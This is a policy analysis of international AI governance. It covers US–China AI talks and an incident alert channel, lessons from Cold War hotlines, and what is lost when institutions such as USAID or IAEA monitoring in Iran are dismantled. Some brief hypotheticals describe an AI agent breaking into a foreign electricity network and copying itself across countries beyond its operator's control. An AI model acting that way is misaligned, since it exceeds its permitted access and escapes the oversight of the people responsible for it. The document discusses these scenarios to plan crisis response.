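| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature; too few ratifications by end of 2025 | None | Council of Europe secretariat | Treaty text | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Being set up | No Western members | Headquarters in Shanghai | Founding agreement | None stated |
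| Pax Silica | Yes; new declaration in November | None | US State Department fund | Supply chain commitments | None stated |

Almost every forum still meets, but the most useful results have come from the evaluators' network, the two scientific reports and the OECD's reporting. Permanent staff at existing institutions do much of the routine work for these efforts, so it can continue between meetings and after leaders lose interest. Each also produces something specific, such as a guide or an assessment, that even governments with no part in it can use. None of them depends on American leadership. The United States could chair the network, give up the chair and remain a member without stopping the network's work.

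These forums have also lasted because they require so little of governments. No government has to change a policy because of a testing guide or a scientific report, so an unsympathetic government has little reason to destroy the forum that produced it. But this also means the forums have no authority in an emergency. A forum that could order a model's shutdown, or even require governments to report incidents, would meet much more resistance.

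These forums are also less independent of one another than the table suggests. The International AI Safety Report and the evaluators' network both rely on Britain, so a British government that lost interest in AI safety could weaken two of the most productive forums without withdrawing from either.

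## Could the United States and China manage an AI emergency together?

China has never belonged to the network of public AI evaluators, so Chinese and American government testers have no regular way to compare results. If a model from one country did serious damage in the other, the two governments would have to rely on direct contacts. They have started official talks on AI twice, first in an attempt that lapsed within a year and again in 2026.

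### Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the agencies on both sides, reports that the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American delegation. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement.

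In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It was easy to make because it was already American policy and included no way to check compliance. In mid-2026 the Asia Society still considered it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The Geneva channel and the State Department envoy's post both disappeared after Donald Trump took office in January 2025. The talks had no treaty, budget or permanent staff, so nobody had to close them, and the new administration did not hold another round.

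### The second attempt

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new dialogue as a result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that the dialogue had been discussed but not yet formalised.

Relations on AI then got worse before they improved. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side, said the biggest AI risk for America was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's model. China called the accusation groundless.

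Twelve days later, Bessent met in New York with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations with the United States. Bessent told reporters that he had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposal. China Daily's account, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about trade and has one sentence on AI.

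China accepted within a week. When Xi visited Washington on 24 and 25 September, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with another session due in November. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. Both accounts are fair, because the governments published separate texts and neither gave any terms. A week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington would propose.

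Bessent gave the fullest account of American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two countries' interests would not always coincide, but he expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the planned dialogue mentioned neither topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

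Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. Trump said it was positive to have at least minimal safeguards. When asked what the safeguards would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

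The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers far more than the Lima statement but is much less firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored.

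The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place. The two presidents may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi plans to attend, according to АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

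### What is agreed and what is working

| Arrangement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Agreed in writing in 2024; no verification |
| AI dialogue | Agreed in writing; met in September; November session unconfirmed |
| AI incident channel | Agreed in writing, without terms; not yet working in mid-November |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | Both sides have agreed to sign one |
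| Human involvement in major military operations | Announced by Bessent; no written text |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Announced as an American expectation |
| Direct contact between senior officials | Working |

Only the last row describes something the two governments could use today. VOA, citing Reuters' sources, reports that communication about AI has relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. That could work well if Bessent and He were both available and willing to talk, but it would be less useful in the middle of the night or after one of them had left office.

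The incident channel is only ten weeks old, so it is too early to say that it has failed. The two governments also chartered a Board of Trade in May, and the White House said in September that it had begun operating. But the Chinese Commerce Ministry dates the board's first meeting to 13 November, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The board's working group on agriculture met in Beijing ten days later, as Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports. So even a body that both presidents wanted, on a subject their officials knew well, took about six months to hold its first meeting.

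The AI talks also depend on the trade talks. Bessent and He lead both, and their officials prepared the November session through the trade consultations. This gives the AI talks regular meetings and access to both presidents. But the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and a new trade war could end the AI talks too.

### The expertise-authority gap

The Asia Society argues that mistrust is only part of the problem. It finds that China, like the United States, has an expertise-authority gap, meaning that the people who test AI models are separate from those who make decisions about them. This gap kept the US center out of the decision on Anthropic's models in June. In a joint emergency, each government would have to bridge the gap between its own testers and decision-makers before it could give the other a reliable answer.

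The table summarises the Asia Society's account of the main bodies.

| Body | What it contributes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| The US center | Tests models and works closely with developers | Power over releases; political standing |
| National Security Agency | Classified cyber expertise and bureaucratic weight | A suitable role in early talks with China, as an intelligence agency |
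| National Cyber Director's office and CISA | Cyber coordination and network defence | Expertise in how models behave |
| Energy Department | Classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024 | A role in the talks so far |
| Treasury | Leads the talks; has the president's trust | AI specialists; enough staff |
| State Department | Diplomacy and arms control | Ability to test models |
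| **China** | | |
| Cyberspace Administration | Registers AI services and requires security assessments | A specialist evaluator of frontier risks |
| Ministry of Industry and planning commission | Standards, computing infrastructure and investment | A focus on frontier safety |
| Foreign ministry | Represents China in AI talks | Technical staff, rank and budget |
| Police and state security ministries | Cybercrime and intelligence | Close links with the institutes that test models |
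| Military | Knowledge of military uses of AI | A place in the civilian chain of command |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Connects leading research institutes | Authority; does no testing itself |

The two countries' technical bodies are also hard to pair. The US center is a government agency, while the Chinese association is a network of institutes, a few of which test models. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist. American officials, including those from the US center, have had little serious contact with Chinese safety researchers.

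Since the Asia Society published its study, Trump has created the Super Intelligence Force, whose members met the companies in the administration's AI accord on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Authority in Washington is now clearer, but Bessent, who runs the talks with China, is not one of the force's four leaders, and neither he nor they can test a model without help. It is not publicly known who would assess a Chinese warning if the Treasury received one.

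A simple warning requires little expertise. An official only has to know that something has happened and be allowed to tell the other side. The gap in expertise matters more when the receiving government has to judge whether the warning is true and decide what to do. It would matter most if the two governments tried to investigate together.

### Did Geneva fail because generalists staffed it?

The Asia Society says the Geneva channel ended because general diplomats and security officials ran it. On this view, bodies with technical capacity and authority over frontier models would have been more likely to keep it going.

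The timing suggests that the change of US administration was not the main reason the talks stalled. In August 2024 both governments said they would hold a second round, but none took place in the five months before Biden left office, even though the people who had run the first round in Geneva were largely still in their jobs. Distrust explains the delay at least as well, since each side had used the Geneva meeting to complain about the other's policies. China also had a good reason to wait for the result of the US election.

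The new president's priorities account for much of what happened in 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI and brought in his own security staff. Technical staff might have stayed, as many of the US center's testers did, but they could not have kept negotiating with China without the president's approval.

The 2026 talks are the best evidence against the claim. Bessent, a finance minister, and He, a vice-premier for trade, agreed on an incident channel. The Geneva delegations did not, even though both Americans there held technology posts and were closer to AI. By 2026, Trump wanted a deal, and the attack on Hugging Face and models such as Mythos had made the danger easier to see.

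The Asia Society is more convincing about what happens after leaders agree. It accepts that distrust is fundamental, but argues that without capable agencies, leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". That fits the autumn of 2026, when the two presidents had approved a channel but nobody had published a rule for using it. Whether talks happen seems to depend on political interest, while staffing seems to affect what they achieve. More technical staff would probably have made the Geneva talks more useful without saving them.

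### Three older crisis lines

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August 1963. Each side wrote in its own language over a teleprinter, which gave translators time to work and left a written record. Operators sent test messages every hour to catch faults quickly.

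The line proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship, not to join the war. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken the flights for an intervention. An AI incident could cause a similar mistake. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, fears that one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

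The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers do more routine work, exchanging the notices that arms control agreements require, for example before a missile test. Washington and Moscow agreed to create them in September 1987 and opened them the next year. The American center is in the State Department, which has recently cut many jobs. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the link between the centers for serious cyber incidents too, making it the closest precedent for an AI channel. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election.

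The centres have survived several changes of president and the collapse of relations over Ukraine. In November 2024, Russia used the link to notify the United States shortly before it fired a new type of ballistic missile at Ukraine. The centres have probably lasted because sending a notice is routine and requires no concessions. They have not stopped either government from doing what it wanted.

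American experience with China has been worse. On 4 February 2023 the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two defence ministries had been linked by telephone since 2008, so the equipment was not the problem. In 1999, according to The Straits Times, American officials could not reach Chinese leaders after US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

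Chinese strategists have long argued that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, so refusing a call helps keep them away. This reasoning applies less well to AI accidents. A government whose hospitals or banks are under attack from a foreign company's AI agent gains nothing by refusing to find out whose agent it is. But Beijing might still refuse to talk to show anger, especially if it suspected the attack was deliberate.

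### What a working channel needs

The older lines suggest six requirements for an AI channel.

| Requirement | 1963 hotline | Risk reduction centres | US–China defence link in 2023 | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Leaders' judgement | Set by agreements | Case by case | None published |
| Staffed desk | Day and night | Day and night | Call arranged on request | None named |
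| Message format | Written, in the sender's language | Standard forms | Conversation | None published |
| Authentication | Coded tapes | Dedicated secure link | Secure line | None published |
| Authority to reply | National leaders | Routine notices | Needed political approval | Senior officials, case by case |
| Drills | Hourly tests | Routine traffic | Did not ensure an answer | None announced |

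Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese electricity supplier's network on a Saturday night.

The government has nothing to send unless the company notices the break-in and reports it. Paul Triolo's call for domestic reporting rules applies to this step. Under the timetable that the White House announced on 3 December, companies in the AI accord will have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. But CNA's list of the commitments includes no duty to tell the government when a model enters someone else's system. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at a Singapore research institute, told The Straits Times that the lack of private-sector involvement was an important gap in the plan.

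American officials then have to decide whether the event is serious enough to report. Without an agreed threshold, they could spend the first hours arguing. In a case like Hugging Face, a useful threshold would allow a warning before anyone knew whose model was responsible. But a threshold set too low would flood both governments with minor reports and expose companies' weaknesses to a rival.

The threshold in Trump's June executive order won't help, because it is classified and covers what a model can do rather than what it has done. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 may be a better starting point because it is public, includes cyber misuse and loss of control, and grades risks by severity. The two governments also use different names for the subject. The White House says the leaders chose "super intelligence", while Chinese documents still refer to AI. A spokesperson for China's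 foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Sina's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The difference may be harmless, but officials will need to agree on which systems the channel covers.

Someone must then be on duty to receive the warning. Saturday night in Washington is Sunday morning in Beijing, so a desk staffed only during office hours in either capital would miss a warning sent then. Duty officers on both sides need a list of experts to call at any hour and enough training to understand a technical message.

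A standard form would save time in translation. It could have fields for what happened, when it began, which systems it affected, whether the sender believes it was an accident, what the sender is doing about it, and what help or information the sender wants. Officials could leave unknown fields blank and send updates.

The Chinese duty officer must also be sure that the message is real. AI can imitate a person's voice and writing, and an agent that has broken into one network might be able to send messages from another. The channel should therefore use dedicated equipment and encryption keys that the two governments exchange in person. For the 1963 hotline, each side supplied the coded tapes for its own messages, so neither had to reveal its best encryption methods.

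The duty officer should then be free to reply without waiting for a minister, at least to confirm receipt and answer simple factual questions. This may be the hardest condition for China to meet. The Asia Society points out that China's foreign and commerce ministries cannot direct the security services or the military, and the refusal in 2023 shows how easily the need for political approval can hold up an answer. He Lifeng ranks much higher, but he is responsible for the economy. Washington could face a similar delay if the Treasury, the Super Intelligence Force and the National Security Agency all wanted to approve the reply.

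Drills would reveal such problems before they mattered. A weekly test message would require almost no resources, and an exercise based on the July attack could show whether the form made sense and who had to approve what. Regular messages would also make silence informative. If a desk answered every test for a year and then stopped, either it had broken down or its staff had been ordered not to reply.

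None of this requires the two governments to trust each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that an alert system requires them only to accept that they share vulnerabilities. The 1963 hotline supports that view, since Washington and Moscow set it up less than a year after coming close to nuclear war.

### How far the leaders will go

Trump has set narrow limits on cooperation with China. After the September summit he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that, with the country leading in AI, he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent says the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead.

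Xi's limits concern American pressure on China. In July he called on countries to oppose stretching national security too far in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, according to Hoje Macau's *IA* (2026). He was probably referring to American chip controls. Beijing says it takes safety seriously but has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two presidents had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and prevent misuse, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

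An incident channel fits within both sets of limits, because a warning doesn't slow development or give the other side a model. Common rules for developers would be much harder to agree on. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has put pre-release testing on the American agenda, but only as an exchange of methods. Trump is unlikely to accept a joint requirement, and Xi would have little reason to accept one that came with export controls.

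A joint response would also require more than a warning. Investigators might need the other country's activity logs, details of the software flaw, or access to the model itself. Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires such access, but officials in Washington can easily mistake this for an attempt to obtain American technology. Cyberattacks are the most likely subject of an alert, but also one of the most sensitive, because each government spies on the other's networks. The Asia Society thinks technical work may be easier to begin on weapons risks, since neither country wants terrorists or other states to learn how to build nuclear or biological weapons.

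Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. For the next year or two, the two governments could probably do no more than contain their own companies' systems and quickly tell each other what they know. In the case of the Chinese electricity supplier, that might be enough if the American company still controlled its agent. If the agent had copied itself onto computers in both countries, each government would need the other to act, and the two have no agreed procedure for requesting that.

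## What is lost when an institution is dismantled, and can it be rebuilt?

When the American and Chinese talks on AI in Geneva lapsed, little was lost except the contacts themselves. A government that dismantles an institution usually has more to lose, which may include the staff's unwritten know-how, relationships abroad, continuous records, legal authority, and other states' confidence that it will keep its commitments. AI institutions are too young to show which of these can be recovered, so the best evidence comes from older institutions.

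| What is lost | Main case | How far it can come back |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how | US arms control staff | Partly, and faster if former staff return |
| Relationships abroad | US cyber and Asia diplomats | Usually, but over years |
| Continuous records | Nuclear inspections in Iran | New records can start, but the gap often stays |
| Legal authority | Inspection rights in Iran | Quickly, if everyone who must agree still does |
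| Other states' belief in commitments | The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran | Slowly, because other states decide |

These are rough judgements from a few cases. Staff numbers, dates and quantities of uranium are fairly well measured, but much of the evidence on know-how and relationships is testimony, often from people who lost their jobs.

### Know-how in American arms control

Arms treaty negotiators rely partly on unwritten knowledge, such as why an earlier delegation accepted an odd clause. From 1961, many of the Americans with this knowledge worked in an independent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. A 1998 law abolished the agency, and its work moved to the State Department in April 1999. By 2025 the department had reshuffled its arms control offices four times, according to Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*.

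The best-documented reshuffle took place in 2005 and 2006, when the State Department merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in *State Department* (2009). The number of posts in the affected bureaus fell only from 440 in 2004 to 434 in 2008. But officials told the auditors that the office overseeing the IAEA and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had lost 9 of its 14 staff. In the 2006 fiscal year, 12% of the merged bureau's civil servants left, compared with about 8% across the department. The attrition rates come from the department's own data, but the claim that the merger contributed to them is based on documents and interviews with officials.

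There were good reasons to reorganise. In 2004 the department's inspector general had found unclear lines of authority and uneven workloads. Nonproliferation staff had too much to do, while some arms control staff were embarrassed at how little they had. One senior official said the merger had reduced the staff working on strategic arms talks with Russia from 22 people in three offices to four people in one.

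Four years later a new president wanted a treaty with Russia, and the two countries negotiated New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, in about a year. Either enough know-how had survived in those four people and elsewhere in the government, or the new negotiators learned quickly. The loss was therefore smaller than you would expect from the staff numbers, at least for a subject where negotiators could copy from decades of earlier treaties between the two countries.

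The auditors could not tell whether the merger had worked, because the department had set no measurable goals for it. They also found that, ten years after the old agency closed, the department's manual still did not define each bureau's responsibilities. More knowledge is lost when staff leave if they have had to rely on memory for who does what.

### The 2025 State Department cuts

In July 2025 the State Department cut about 1,350 posts. Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* reports that the cyber bureau's office for relations with other countries lost about five people, roughly half its team. The bureau had also expected to take in staff, including AI specialists and quantum computing scientists, from two offices that dealt with science and emerging technology, but a former official said the department had largely eliminated both offices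 instead. These details come from anonymous officials and an unofficial list of the cuts, so the numbers are approximate.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio also merged the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, which the Obama administration had reorganised in 2010. Current and former officials cited by Kimball expected the merger to weaken the government's work on both subjects. One assistant secretary would replace two, and the under-secretary above them would also take on drugs, policing and terrorism, so senior officials would have less time for nuclear matters. The officials also feared that cuts and retirements would remove specialists other agencies relied on.

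Schwartz and Wier (2025), both former deputy assistant secretaries of state, take a different view of the merger. In *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration’s Plans*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they argue that the real obstacle to arms control is that Russia and China don't want to negotiate seriously or keep agreements. They found the division between the old bureaus hard to explain, since both had offices working on biological weapons and on multilateral nuclear affairs. They also think a larger group of bureaus under one under-secretary would have more influence in a department that usually favours officials responsible for particular regions.

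The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Schwartz and Wier call the proposed staff cuts concerning and say funding and support for the specialists will matter much more than whether the bureaus merge. Their point about Russia and China does more to explain why there is no new treaty than to show that the United States would be ready if either country changed its mind. The history of New START gives some reason to think a merged bureau could cope if it kept some experienced people.

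The administration says the merger has already worked. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026), the under-secretary responsible, told the Senate that the merger was "long overdue" because the two bureaus had often been at odds. He said that in just over six months the merged bureau had brought one agreement on civil nuclear cooperation into force and finished negotiating five more. A new Bureau of Emerging Threats has taken on security risks from AI and other technologies. These are real results, but civil nuclear agreements don't show whether the merged bureau could negotiate limits on weapons or check that another country was keeping to them.

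### Relationships abroad

The July cuts also closed the office that managed American relations with ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, and coordinated the diplomatic response to China in the South China Sea. Its staff had just helped prepare Rubio for a trip to Malaysia, and the department announced the layoffs while he was flying home. In Michigan Public's *State Dept. cuts China experts as administration says countering Beijing top priority* (2025), one dismissed officer said nobody had prepared to hand over the office's duties, although the department had told Congress in May of the planned closure. The department replied that other offices would take over any essential work.

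The way American diplomacy works gives some support to the dismissed staff's claim that they are hard to replace, though they have an interest in saying so and the department has an interest in denying it. Foreign service officers change posts every two or three years, so they must keep getting to know new people. The dismissed staff were civil servants, who often stay for many years and introduce each new arrival to the right people abroad. A government can replace an ordinary contact within one posting, but it may need much longer to replace someone whom officials in several countries have known for a decade.

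Nobody seems to have measured how much influence the United States lost through these closures. *At war with diplomacy* (Conley Tyler and Hamblin, 2025) suggests the damage may be among the hardest to reverse, because a government can't easily rebuild a group of highly skilled diplomats. It also notes that American spending on international affairs almost halved between 1985 and 2000. The United States still had a large diplomatic service afterwards, so the 2025 cuts need not be permanent either.

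### Continuity of knowledge in Iran

Nuclear inspectors rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of a country's nuclear material and equipment. They count everything once, then use seals, cameras and repeated visits to check that nobody has moved it. If the monitoring stops, they can count again later, but they can't tell what happened in between.

In Iran this record broke in stages. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear work and accept wider inspections, which began in January 2016. President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would leave the agreement. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran began dropping its commitments exactly a year later and had stopped carrying them out altogether by 23 February 2021.

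Some monitoring equipment stayed in place after that, but inspectors could not get proper access to it. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, quoted the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warning that confidence in the record was declining. In June 2022 Iran removed all the cameras and other devices installed under the agreement.

The removal ended the record for heavy water, uranium ore concentrate, centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and the main centrifuge parts. The IAEA says it will not be able to restore it. Its inspectors could still count the more than 20,000 centrifuges in Iran's declared enrichment plants, but they did not know how many others Iran had made and stored.

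The IAEA's record of Iran's enriched uranium lasted three years longer, until Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. By the agency's last estimate, Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that 440.9 kg, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

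Inspectors may be able to rebuild the uranium record, though Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) describes the task as long and difficult. They could weigh what they found and compare it with the last estimate. If they found 400 kg of the estimated 441 kg of the most enriched uranium, for example, they would have to work out whether the other 41 kg was under rubble or hidden. No similar starting figure exists for the centrifuges Iran made after February 2021.

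By November 2026 the inspectors had not returned to the enrichment sites. Grossi said the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier and that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other site. That month the IAEA's governing board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

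Few losses of capacity have been measured this well, but the IAEA was not dismantled. It kept its inspectors and budget but lost access in Iran. The American exit, Iran's decision to remove the equipment, and the bombing that ended the uranium inspections all contributed to the loss. Even while inspectors were in the country, they did not see everything. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several sites.

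Closing an agency can also interrupt record-keeping in other countries. Andrew Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development (USAID) under George W. Bush, says its closure in 2025 ended a system that tracked births, deaths and disease outbreaks around the world. In Truthout's *Global Health Workers Describe Impact*, he warns that the world may now be slower to notice a new epidemic. Researchers can recover part of such a record by surveying parents about earlier births and deaths, but an outbreak that nobody noticed at the time is much harder to reconstruct.

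### Legal authority

Inspectors need a legal right to enter a site, and a government can withdraw that right quickly. Iran's standard agreement with the IAEA covers the facilities it has declared. The Additional Protocol gives inspectors more information and lets them visit other places. Iran signed it in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and again under the 2015 agreement until February 2021. After Iran stopped applying it in 2006, the wider inspections took almost ten years to resume, even though the protocol's text was ready throughout.

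A later attempt was much faster but did not last. On 9 September 2025, less than three months after the bombing ended, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran declared the agreement over 72 days later, on 20 November. Lawyers can restore legal authority in weeks, but it lasts only as long as both governments want it.

Some legal authority expires on a fixed date, even if the parties want to keep it. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the Biden administration had used in 2021, so renewing its limits would require a new treaty and the Senate's approval. DiNanno argues that the treaty was no longer worth having because it didn't include China or cover Russia's shorter-range weapons.

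Kenny and Collinson (2026) note in *U.S. Foreign Assistance* that USAID's legal structure still exists, although the government dismissed nearly all of its 10,000 staff. A later president might be able to revive the agency without asking Congress to create it again, but Kenny and Collinson think it is unlikely to return in a similar form.

### Belief that commitments will hold

A government can rehire its own staff, but it can't make other governments trust it. Iran had accepted limits in return for sanctions relief, and the United States left the agreement less than three years after joining it. When the two countries held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, Grossi attended to advise on inspections. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

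Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. If Iran's leaders believe that inspection reports help choose targets, a new agreement would have to overcome their distrust of the inspectors as well as of Washington.

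It is impossible to say how much of Iran's refusal comes from lost trust. Iran's government has just been bombed and may also find uncertainty about its uranium useful, and Washington has its own reasons to distrust Iran. Schmidt's study of treaty exits is better evidence that leaving a treaty damages relations in general, though it measures cooperation rather than trust.

### USAID and American disaster response

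The closure of USAID is the best recent case of a government dismantling capacity and then having to rebuild some of it. The agency was founded in 1961 and ran most American foreign aid. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about 83% of its awards, and its operations ended on 1 July. The administration said USAID had misspent billions and had little to show for its work since the Cold War. *State Department touts foreign assistance during Hurricane Melissa without USAID* (Khan, 2025) reports that one State Department official also argued that a separate agency was "disconnected from broader foreign policy aims".

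A magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck Myanmar on 28 March 2025, while the closure was under way, and killed more than 3,500 people. The United States pledged $9 million and sent three advisers but no search team. *Where Is the United States?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reports that all three advisers received dismissal emails within days of arriving. The American response to later emergencies can be compared with the number of disaster staff the government had at the time.

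| Emergency | US disaster staff at about that time | People sent |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey and Syria earthquake, February 2023 | More than 1,000 at USAID before the cuts | 225, including 159 in search and rescue |
| Myanmar earthquake, March 2025 | 78 left at USAID | 3 advisers |
| Hurricane Melissa, October 2025 | About 50 at the State Department in July | Response team, two search teams and military helicopters |
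| Venezuela earthquakes, June 2026 | Just over 200 planned for a new State Department bureau | Response team and two search teams with 150 people |

Officials disagree about why the US response in Myanmar was so small. In the BBC's *USAID cuts put US on sidelines of Myanmar aid, former officials say*, Natsios said the White House had tried to send a disaster response team but could not because key officials were on leave. Two other former officials said the US government had cancelled the contracts for transporting search teams. The State Department replied that it still had contracts with the teams themselves and could work through partners without sending people. Rubio said Myanmar's military government made it hard to work there, and the United Nations agreed that the government was limiting aid, according to Arab News.

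Rubio's explanation is partly right. Chinese, Russian and Indian teams did get into the country, but China and Russia had better relations with its rulers, so an American team might have had more trouble. Three former officials told the BBC that the cuts had probably led to deaths, though nobody has established how many people a larger American team would have saved. The Center for Global Development's *We Don’t Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* reports that the wider effect of the cuts is also unknown, because representative data from the affected places do not exist.

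Seven months later the United States responded well to Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October. In *Trump's Disaster Aid Rebound*, Vigersky assessed the response on 15 indicators, including speed, logistics and funding, and called it a textbook response. Helicopters reached Kingston within two days, and the United States provided $37 million in two weeks. Vigersky used to lead USAID response teams, so his praise is more persuasive than the department's own. The department said "alarmists" had been wrong to predict that closing USAID would hamper its work in a crisis.

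The capability returned quickly because the search teams had worked for USAID under contract and were never part of the agency. The teams were based in Fairfax County, Virginia, and Los Angeles County, California, and their members kept their training and equipment when the federal government lost the ability to send them. The State Department also still had some experienced civil servants, USAID's old warehouses and help from the military. A new contract can restore that kind of capacity in months.

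Luck also helped. Jamaica has a working government, and its main airport reopened quickly. Vigersky thinks a direct hit on Haiti would have gone much worse. The administration had cut about 59% of its life-saving programmes there, including food stocks and cash reserves that could have supported up to half a million people in a hurricane season. Jamaica and Haiti are also close to the United States and politically important to it. In 2023 USAID had 11 response teams active in different crises, and the smaller staff has not faced a comparable load.

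The government has since rebuilt more of what it closed. In March 2026 the State Department announced a disaster bureau with about 200 staff in Washington and 12 regional hubs, according to Associated Press' *US to set up 12 regional disaster response hubs* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Reorganizes Foreign Aid at Fraction of USAID’s Size* (2026) puts the new staff at about a third of the equivalent USAID workforce. If the old total was more than 1,000, the ratio looks closer to a fifth, but that total probably includes contractors.

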